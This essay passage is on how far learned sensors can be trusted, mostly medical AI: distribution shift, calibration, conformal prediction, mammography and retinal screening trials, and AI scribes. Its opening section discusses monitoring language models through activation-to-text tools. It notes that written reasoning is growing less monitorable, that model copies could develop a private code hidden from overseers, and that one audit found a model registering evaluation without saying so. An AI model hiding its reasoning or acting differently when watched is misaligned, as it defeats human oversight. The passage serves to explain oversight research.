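Researchers studying the inside of a large language model are in a similar position. Its activations are long lists of numbers, and no reference gives their meaning. Developers used to rely largely on the reasoning that models write out before answering, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Instruments that directly inspect activations are therefore becoming more important.

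*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such instrument, made of two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a passage of English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the passage alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the English is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a passage about gardening stood for something else, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Success would then show only that one part of the system agreed with another, as with Roxanne's matches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so they tested the passages in other ways. They found that the passages became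 more informative as training went on, for instance about a user's occupation when the conversation gave clues to it. They also found that automated investigators were better at uncovering what was wrong with models deliberately trained to misbehave when they had access to the passages.

Testing a sensor on a planted fault is a little like checking a thermometer at the freezing point of water, because researchers already know the correct answer. The test doesn't establish how well the sensor detects faults that nobody planted, which may look different inside the model.

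Earlier instruments failed something like Regnault's test. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how, in 2024 and 2025, different teams mapped the concepts inside the same model and got different maps. A pattern that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. People who used such maps to detect lies generally did no better than with simpler methods. Some newer instruments are improving when tested against known answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J++ lens, a refined version of one such instrument, recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Researchers can test this with questions whose intermediate steps they already know.

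According to Lindsey, by December 2026 translating activations into text had become practical enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on it, but the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator can still use the text as a lead. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, translated passages indicated that the model had registered that it was being evaluated, although it had not written this down. The investigator can then remove the signs of a test from the prompt and see whether the model behaves differently. The result of that experiment doesn't depend on the translation.

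## Whether tested reliability carries over to new conditions

Checking a clinic's software shows how it did on the cases checked, but default trust concerns the next case. A nurse can reasonably rely on the next output if the software stays reliable when conditions change, or if its failures come with some warning. People tend to think their eyesight has both advantages. It works in towns they have never visited, and drivers in fog can tell that they can't see far.

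### Why accuracy changes when the software doesn't

A test score is an average over the cases in the test. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of images from fixed X-ray machines and 75% of images from portable ones. A hospital where 90% of images come from fixed machines will measure an accuracy of 93%, while a hospital where only 20% do will measure 79%. Testing the classifier at the first hospital and then using it at the second would be an example of distribution shift.

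Several things can change between two places. People screened at a van are less likely to be sick than people at a clinic. A new X-ray machine can make the same disease look different. In a district where many people have scars from old infections, a shadow that usually means active tuberculosis elsewhere may usually mean a healed infection.

Engineers can sometimes undo a change in the signal. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that cleaning up recordings of the heart's electrical activity raised a model's AUROC on one outside dataset from 0.741 to 0.992. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with a condition above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. This kind of cleaning would not help with the scars if they look the same as active disease.

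### Shortcuts

Shift is especially damaging when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. Relying on such a feature, like the shoulder space in the Covid detector's images, improves a model's score both in training and in a test on held-out images from the same source.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative because they reflected a doctor's judgement, but the patients who need the software have not yet seen a doctor, so they have no marks.

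Chest X-rays also contain many details that a network could learn to rely on instead of signs of disease. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, list text markers, pacemakers, breathing tubes and chest drains. A network that learned to recognise drains could do well at detecting collapsed lungs in treated patients but miss them in untreated ones. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. This shows that the images contain many such details, though it doesn't prove that diagnostic networks use them.

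### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues use a simple epidemic model to show how the underspecification that worried Duede arises. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose the early case counts show a growth rate of 0.2 a day. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit perfectly, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But with the first pair, the model forecasts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%. Because both pairs fit the early data, the forecast a researcher gets depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

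A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and a vast number of different settings for them fit its data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the same images, heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated one. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test.

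Underspecification differs from the problem with the ink, where retrained copies of a network should all tend to use the ink because it improves their score on the training data. With underspecification, some copies may be good, but the usual test can't identify them. Engineers can look for the problem by training several copies and comparing them on images altered in ways that matter in practice, though this covers only the changes they think of. A hospital normally receives a single copy, and an update may replace it with one that has the same test score but different weaknesses.

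### What happens at another hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. They tested the networks on 21,834 other images from the Center, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The ground-truth labels for the Stanford and Hanoi images were the consensus of several radiologists, while the NIH labels came from an automated search of written reports.

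The networks remained good at ranking patients. The better network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford on the findings the two sites shared. On the findings the team could compare in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Hanoi labels were more accurate.

The thresholds transferred much worse. The same network flagged 42% of the images labelled with oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, at the NIH, but only one of 121 at Stanford. It still tended to score images with oedema above images without it, but nearly all the scores fell below the threshold set at the NIH. A hospital can correct this by choosing a new threshold using local cases with known answers, but a doctor who sees only "no oedema" on the screen cannot detect the problem.

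False alarms can increase just as sharply. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports that a model that predicts death from electrocardiograms wrongly flagged about a quarter of the people who survived at the medical centre that developed it (75.8% specificity), but about two-thirds of those who survived among UK Biobank volunteers (32.8% specificity).

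Changing the threshold helps little if a network can no longer reliably rank abnormal recordings above normal ones. Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, trained nine deep networks to detect abnormal heart sounds in recordings from 753 children. On held-out children, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.90. On a mixed collection, mostly of adults and recorded with various equipment, the best network reached only 0.738. Kutlu and Çolak then used the correct labels to choose the best possible threshold for each network, but the average of sensitivity and specificity rose by only about two percentage points.

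Another test used 1,000 clean recordings made in a uniform way. One network detected 0.4% of the abnormal recordings at its standard threshold, but would have detected 82% at the best threshold. Another network scored 0.862 on the children's recordings, 0.601 on the mixed collection and 0.985 on the clean one. A buyer relying on its original score of 0.862 would have expected too much of it on the mixed collection and too little on the clean one.

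Other models perform nearly as well on data from a new hospital. *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* describes a model that detects a weakly pumping heart from its electrical signals, with an AUROC of 0.953 at one hospital and 0.947 at another. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), chest X-ray networks trained on images from a Boston hospital lost 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUROC on images from Stanford and the NIH.

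Rafferty and Rajan also ran the Boston-to-Stanford test, with seven networks, and got nearly the opposite result. Their networks scored between 0.76 and 0.89 in Boston but between 0.50 and 0.58 at Stanford, which is close to guessing. They had fewer than 30,000 training images, compared with more than 150,000 in the other study, and the two teams prepared their images differently. It is hard to say which difference mattered most. But the pair of hospitals clearly doesn't determine the size of the loss, so a buyer can't infer how well one product will work at a new hospital from how well another did.

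Further training on local data can recover part of the performance a model loses at a new site. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reports that the performance of a model for detecting a tear in the body's main artery fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital, then rose to 0.74 after further training on that hospital's cases, for which someone had to supply the correct answers.

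### How human perception fails

Comparing these results with an idealised human observer would be unfair, because human vision is subject to systematic illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in tails, even to someone who has just measured them. A straight stick looks bent where it enters water. Almost everyone with normal sight experiences these illusions.

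People also miss things in plain view. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Twenty of them did not report the gorilla and had no sign that they had missed anything, although eye-tracking showed that most of the 20 had looked straight at it.

Human accuracy changes with prevalence too. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A radiologist reading images in a screening van may likewise miss a larger share of cases because she rarely sees the disease. A typical classifier gives an image the same score regardless of how many healthy people were scanned before.

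A model that loses some accuracy at a new clinic may still do better than a trained human listener. Kutlu and Çolak cite a screening study in which experienced practitioners listening to the hearts of older adults detected only 44% of significant valve disease.

People do have long experience of one another's mistakes. They know, for example, to distrust their judgement of colour under a street lamp. This experience protects them against familiar illusions, but it did not help the radiologists who missed the gorilla.

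### Whether people and models fail on the same cases

Until a few years ago, people recognised distorted pictures far better than any model. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 people with dozens of models on six distortions unlikely to appear even in huge collections of web images, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles or covering it with geometric shapes. The best model did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and much better on the other three.

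But the models did not make the same mistakes as the people. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. In the earlier example of two classifiers with 90% accuracy, κ is 0 if their errors are independent and about 0.78 if they share most of them. Li and colleagues found κ values from 0 to 0.4 between people and newer models, about the same range as for older models, even though the newer models were more accurate.

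Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy, so that they could compare people and models at the same level of difficulty. One person's mistakes predicted another person's better than they predicted those of almost any model. Models trained on pictures together with text came closest to people. Under heavy blur, an older family of image networks had an error consistency with people close to zero. (The data came from only four people per distortion level, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is devoted to how uncertain such estimates can be.)

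A radiologist and a model that fail on different patients will catch more of each other's mistakes than two radiologists with the same blind spots. But someone relying on the model alone can't decide when to doubt it by judging which images look difficult, because the model may fail on images she finds easy.

### Adversarial images and strange errors

Adversarial images are the extreme case. Someone with access to a network can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score for a wrong answer, then change every pixel slightly in that direction. Suppose a simplified network just adds up weighted pixels, and an image has 102,400 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and a typical weight of 0.05. Changing each pixel by 0.001 is invisible, but the changes add up to about 5.1 in log-odds, enough to raise the probability of the wrong answer from 10% to 95%.

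Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, stresses that networks often give wrong answers with more than 99% confidence when shown images altered to fool them. Vulnerability varies a lot between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks of this kind succeeded about 2% of the time against one model and much more often against others. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that such images also shifted the answers of people who saw them for a fraction of a second.

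Most clinics don't expect anyone to tamper with their X-rays, and attacking a network is a poor way to measure how often it fails on ordinary patients. But networks also give bizarre answers to some unaltered photographs. Some philosophers call a mistake a "strange error" if it looks wildly wrong to people and results from something in the input that they wouldn't notice or would consider irrelevant. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such answer, people would doubt that Roger knew what a cube was, even if he identified cubes more accurately than they did.

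The argument is that two equally accurate sources may not deserve equal trust. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and a program diagnoses 990 correctly. The doctor's 50 mistakes are mostly understandable confusions between similar conditions, and her colleagues know when to expect them. The program's ten mistakes might include mistaking a brain tumour for meningitis in a scan that no specialist would find difficult.

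The size of a mistake matters less when a sensor has only two possible answers. Software that reports either "tuberculosis likely" or "tuberculosis unlikely" can't give an absurd answer. In some settings, an absurd answer is even safer than a plausible one, because the user will notice it. Unpredictable mistakes are a more serious problem than large ones, because a nurse who doesn't know what triggers a program's mistakes can't recognise a reason to doubt a result when she sees one.

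This is a reason to consider more than the success rate, but it doesn't make the doctor the better choice. If the program's ten errors do no more harm per patient than the doctor's 50, choosing the doctor because her errors are easier to understand would hurt more people. A hospital that can afford both could have the doctor check the program's outputs, since she would catch many of the errors that seem strange to her.

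### What a confidence score means

A model's confidence could still serve as a warning if it fell when the model was likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a tuberculosis classifier, this means 80% of the patients who get a score of 0.8 have the disease. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. At a clinic where 20% of patients have tuberculosis, a program that gave everybody a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell one patient from another.

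Calibration also depends on prevalence. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds given the image = strength of the evidence × odds before the image

At the clinic, the odds of tuberculosis before the image are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so an image like this is 4/0.25 = 16 times as common among people with tuberculosis as among people without it. In a screening van where 1% of people have the disease, the same image raises the odds from 1/99 to 16/99, which is a probability of about 14%.

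| Score, calibrated at 20% prevalence | Probability of disease at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 80% |

A clinic that knows the new prevalence can correct every score this way without retraining the model. The correction assumes that sick people in the van produce the same range of images as sick people at the clinic, and that the same holds for healthy people. A new machine may also change the strength of the evidence, and no simple formula gives the new value. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their eye-disease networks and found that their calibration was nearly identical on the four types of camera used in training but clearly differed on a fifth.

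Many developers don't check calibration even in the setting where they developed the model. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure* reviewed studies of models that detect one form of heart failure and found that none had formally assessed calibration.

Scorzato notes that the usual confidence score tends to become more overconfident the further an input lies from the training data. Many networks divide possible images into regions and apply a fixed weighted sum within each, so as an input moves away from the training data in one direction, the gap between the leading answer's score and the others usually grows. The network then converts that gap into a probability close to 1.

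At a new hospital, a network's confidence is still somewhat useful for telling correct flags from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues found that the chance of a correct flag having higher confidence than a wrong one was between 0.61 and 0.69 across their networks and hospitals. They also tested saliency heatmaps and found that a heatmap concentrated on the chest usually didn't indicate that a flag was right. Adding this information to the confidence score improved error detection trivially at best. It made error detection worse for one network in Hanoi, because the relationship between heatmaps and correctness there was the reverse of the one at the NIH.

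### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an image resembles the training data. Engineers can treat a network's internal activity for each image as a point in space, measure how far a new point lies from the training points, and raise a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold. They might set the threshold so that only 5% of familiar images exceed it.

That choice produces many false warnings when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 20 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 16 of them. It will also flag 49 of the 980 familiar ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be false. Users who see this every day may start to ignore the warnings.

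Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that prediction errors grew as patients differed more from those used to develop a model. But when Kutlu and Çolak mapped the internal activity of their heart-sound network, the clean collection lay further from the training recordings than the mixed one, yet the network did far better on the clean one. A detector that examines one image at a time also cannot detect a change in prevalence, because each image may look ordinary.

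Engineers can also run several copies of a model and treat disagreement as a warning. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The error rate rose too, from 24% to 74%, so the warning was correct. But two copies agreed on 49% of the unusual photographs and were both right on at most 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%, almost half of the photographs they agreed on.

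### Declining to answer

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and leave those cases to a person or a laboratory. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the flags from Chapagai and colleagues' better network were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%. The same rule lowered the share of wrong flags at every hospital, by between 6 and 14 percentage points. That improvement is worthwhile, but the remaining flags were still far too unreliable to accept without a check.

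A network also has to abstain on the right cases. Kutlu and Çolak compared four ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. The method that was best at withholding doubtful answers on recordings like those in training didn't reliably assign more uncertainty to recordings from the mixed adult collection. A hospital that tested the four methods only on its own patients would have chosen this one, which might then have kept answering when the recordings changed.

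Cases on which the software withholds a result still have to be assessed another way. A clinic that bought the software because it had no radiologist can't refer them to one. If it sends them all for sputum tests, the number of tests it needs depends on the share of cases withheld, which may rise sharply after a change of machine.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's answers by allowing it to give more than one. Suppose a clinic has laboratory results for 99 patients and wants to be right 90% of the time. It follows these steps:

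1. For each of the 99 patients, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A large result means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.6.
3. For a new patient, it lists every answer that would have a result of 0.6 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.4.

A patient with a score of 0.83 gets a list containing only "tuberculosis". If the score is 0.5, the list contains both "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis", which amounts to abstaining.

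The list has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer however bad the model is, though a bad model produces longer lists. The proof assumes only that the new patient and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived was equally likely. The new patient's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

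This 90%, called the coverage, is an average over all patients. Suppose the lists contain the right answer for 95% of healthy people and 70% of sick people. At 20% prevalence, coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, the promised 90%. On a ward where 60% of patients have tuberculosis, it falls to 80%. In the van it rises to almost 95%, so a manager watching only the coverage would think the method worked better there, even though the lists still leave out tuberculosis for three in ten of the people who have it.

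The clinic can avoid this by following the steps separately for sick and healthy patients. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, which still holds if prevalence changes but not if a new machine changes the images within each group. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee in some such cases by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Their method requires knowing how much more common each kind of image has become. It also assumes that a given image is as likely to indicate disease as it was before, so it doesn't work in a district where the same shadow now usually comes from an old scar.

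Scorzato argues that every estimate of error rests on assumptions that data can't fully justify, and points out that Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before physicists found where they fail. Exchangeability is one of these assumptions. The clinic can find evidence against it, for example if the new images are visibly darker, but can't establish from 99 old cases that the next patient will resemble them.

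Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that doesn't need the assumption. After each case, the program checks whether its list contained the right answer. It makes the next list a little longer after a miss and a little shorter after a success, so over the long run the share of correct lists approaches 90% however conditions change. Too many lists can miss the right answer for a while after a sudden change, and the method works only if the program keeps receiving the right answers, including those for patients it has cleared.

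## What happened where outputs were used without a second check

When a program clears a patient, doctors may not find out for years, if ever, whether it was right. Doctors and scientists have still begun to use some learned sensors without checking every output. The results are easiest to judge where someone arranged in advance to find the mistakes.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, often without symptoms until the patient's sight is in danger. Photographs of the retina show the damage, but there are too few ophthalmologists to examine everyone with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to read these photographs in primary care. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical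 specialty. "Autonomous" means no physician reviews the images before the patient gets a referral to a specialist or goes home.

The evidence behind the program was unusually good. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) reports that the main trial had 900 participants at 10 primary care sites. The investigators set targets beforehand of more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the program reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and that 96.1% of participants had images it could use. The program's results were checked against those of a specialist reading centre, which graded separate and more detailed photographs of the same eyes. In earlier studies with the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had found only 33%, 34% and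 73% of the disease.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease. With those error rates, the program would clear about 829 people, of whom 13 would have the disease. It did better with people who needed immediate evaluation, detecting 97.6% of them. American guidelines advise people with little or no damage to have another examination a year later, which could detect disease missed the first time. But if that examination uses the same program on a similar photograph, it may well miss the disease again.

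Results from ordinary clinics are mostly encouraging. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* pools prospective studies of several AI programs, covering 45,785 patients. Measured against trained human graders, the programs had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92%. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes a Spanish program evaluated in more than 42,000 patients. Used on its own, it would have cut clinicians' workload by more than three-quarters without missing any sight-threatening disease.

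The same review reports a result from the Netherlands, where three retinal specialists graded images that IDx-DR had also read. On the same photographs, the program's sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another, because the two systems set different thresholds for referral. A clinic that read only the first figure might not realise that its own specialists would have referred many of the patients the program had cleared.

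Poor photographs cause a more visible kind of failure, because staff can see when the program rejects an image. When Google tried its eye-screening program in 11 Thai clinics, the program rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, partly because few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. Emma Beede and colleagues, who reported this in 2020, found that nurses were frustrated when they had to refer patients whose photographs looked fine to them.

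The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its readings, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A nurse using it is therefore in something close to one of Goldberg's engineered environments, where other people are responsible for making her trust reasonable. Most of the evidence for such programs still concerns accuracy, as the Croatian review points out, and doesn't show how much eyesight they have saved.

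### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening programmes in Europe commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97% of the images are normal. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of this work. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

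The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers are a good check on negative readings because symptoms reveal most of them, whatever the program or the radiologist concluded. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, in which investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods.

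| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI method met that standard. The interval includes 1, however, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

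Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The percentages in the table imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and those 76 extra cancers account for most of the gain in sensitivity. Some of them might never have made anyone ill, in which case finding them raised the sensitivity without helping the women. But sensitivity improved only for invasive cancers, and not for cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless.

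At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is evidence about replacing a second reader. In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested an AI method in which mammograms that the program classified as low-risk counted as normal without anyone reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that this method left 19,917 of 31,301 mammograms unread. For safety and comparison, two radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way.

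The AI method found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the usual method. It also recalled 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 4.8%, an increase too large to meet the trial's standard. Because the same women went through both methods, the investigators could check the program's "normal" reports against two human readers. Cancers that everyone missed would show up only later, as interval cancers. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026), quotes the investigators' warning that the ethics of relying on AI for first readings need careful thought.

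In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for a program that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist involved. The company's main evidence was PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that radiologists in PRAIM read the images with AI support and chose when to use it. The study was therefore not randomized, and it tested a different use of the program from the one now certified.

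Vara relies heavily on its monitoring system, which tracks changes in equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every mammogram. This should catch a new machine that suddenly shifts the scores. It will be much slower to catch a rise in missed cancers among the mammograms the program clears, because no radiologist reads them. Suppose one in 1,000 of those mammograms shows a cancer. A site that cleared 10,000 would miss cancers in ten women, and those cancers might take two years to appear. If radiologists checked a random 500 of the 10,000, the sample would contain an average of 0.5 cancers.

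Vara doesn't expect programmes to switch at once, and national guidelines will decide whether they are allowed to. England is moving more cautiously. In November 2026 it began inviting women to join a trial of nearly 700,000 women, which will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two specialists for most images. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that a specialist will still see every scan.

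Hospitals short of radiologists might also want AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist's check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers this for the United Kingdom and finds that people must first agree on what "normal" means. An old scar may be harmless to a patient with a cough but important to a doctor looking for past tuberculosis. The article also finds that the UK has no framework for deciding who is accountable when such a report is wrong.

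### Transcripts of things nobody said

A speech recogniser is a learned sensor because it takes in a recording and reports the words spoken. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published tests of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The team judged 38% of these invented passages harmful. In one, Whisper turned a remark about a boy taking an umbrella into an account of someone killing people with a knife.

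A 1% chance of invented text in each short stretch of speech adds up over a conversation. If each conversation had 50 stretches, and the chances were independent, about 39% of conversations would contain some invented text. The tests used a 2023 version of Whisper, and developers have since improved their models, so these figures are not estimates for current products.

Koenecke and colleagues found many of Whisper's inventions by running the same recordings through it twice, because the invented words often differed between runs. This is a problem for Durán's suggestion that a serious error is probably random if it doesn't recur. The particular words did not recur, but Whisper invented words more often in recordings with long pauses, so errors that each looked random came from a systematic tendency.

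In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that about 30,000 clinicians were using a medical transcription product that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla said it had adapted the model to medical language. It also deleted the original audio, citing data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could check it only against her memory of the visit. Patient privacy is a good reason to delete recordings, but deleting them removes the only independent check that could settle what somebody said.

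Newer "AI scribes" listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note, so they can misinterpret the conversation as well as mistranscribe it. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then changed her mind and chose a wrist brace. The scribe's note recorded that she had applied the splint, an error that could occur even with an accurate transcript.

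Errors in real patients' records have often come to light because the patients read those records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a patient in England whose test result was "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the covering of the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of nerve damage of the kind found in multiple sclerosis. Gefen's *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (2026) reports on a woman who found invented drug use in a letter about her. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says the watchdog began its research because patients had been reporting such errors.

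In these cases, the person who caught the error happened to know the truth and read the letter. A patient who knows she has never taken psychedelic mushrooms can correct the record, but she is much less likely to notice a wrong dose or a missing symptom. These cases don't show how often such errors occur.

Ontario's auditor general deliberately looked for errors by reviewing tests of AI scribes with two simulated conversations. Scribes on the province's recommended list regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Officials replied that doctors must review the notes. They also said there had been no reports of harm to patients among the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is somewhat reassuring, but a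 doctor can report harm from a false note only if somebody notices the error.

### Protein structures and stated confidence

Biologists use most predicted protein structures without an experimental structure to check them against. The public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions, but researchers have determined the structures of only a tiny fraction of those proteins by experiment. AlphaFold gives each position in the protein chain a confidence score from 0 to 100, and its developers describe scores above 90 as very high confidence.

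AlphaFold2's original validation was excellent. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest where teams predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so no program can have trained on the answers. It won easily, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as an experiment.

In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked predicted protein structures against 102 maps of where the electrons are in protein crystals. They made the maps without using the published structures, so that earlier interpretations could not bias the comparison. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the maps, the predictions averaged 0.56 and the published structures averaged 0.86. Even in the parts predicted with very high confidence, errors were about twice as large as in experimental structures, and about 10% of those parts had errors too large for detailed work such as drug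 design.

The confidence score is still useful, because errors are generally larger where it is low, but it can't account for everything. A protein may change shape when another molecule binds to it, and AlphaFold2 doesn't receive information about what is bound. Two experiments on the same protein can therefore give two correct structures, while AlphaFold2 predicts one of them or something in between.

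How much this matters depends on what the prediction is used for. A confident prediction is usually reliable enough to show a protein's overall shape. But a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket on the protein's surface may waste months if the predicted pocket is off by the width of an atom. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses, or what Duede calls leads. Chemists are better placed than patients to discover an error, because a drug designed for a wrongly predicted pocket will fail in the test tube.

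### Driverless cars

A driverless car relies on a constant stream of readings and can't wait for someone to check whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. People judge the whole system by what happens on the road. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

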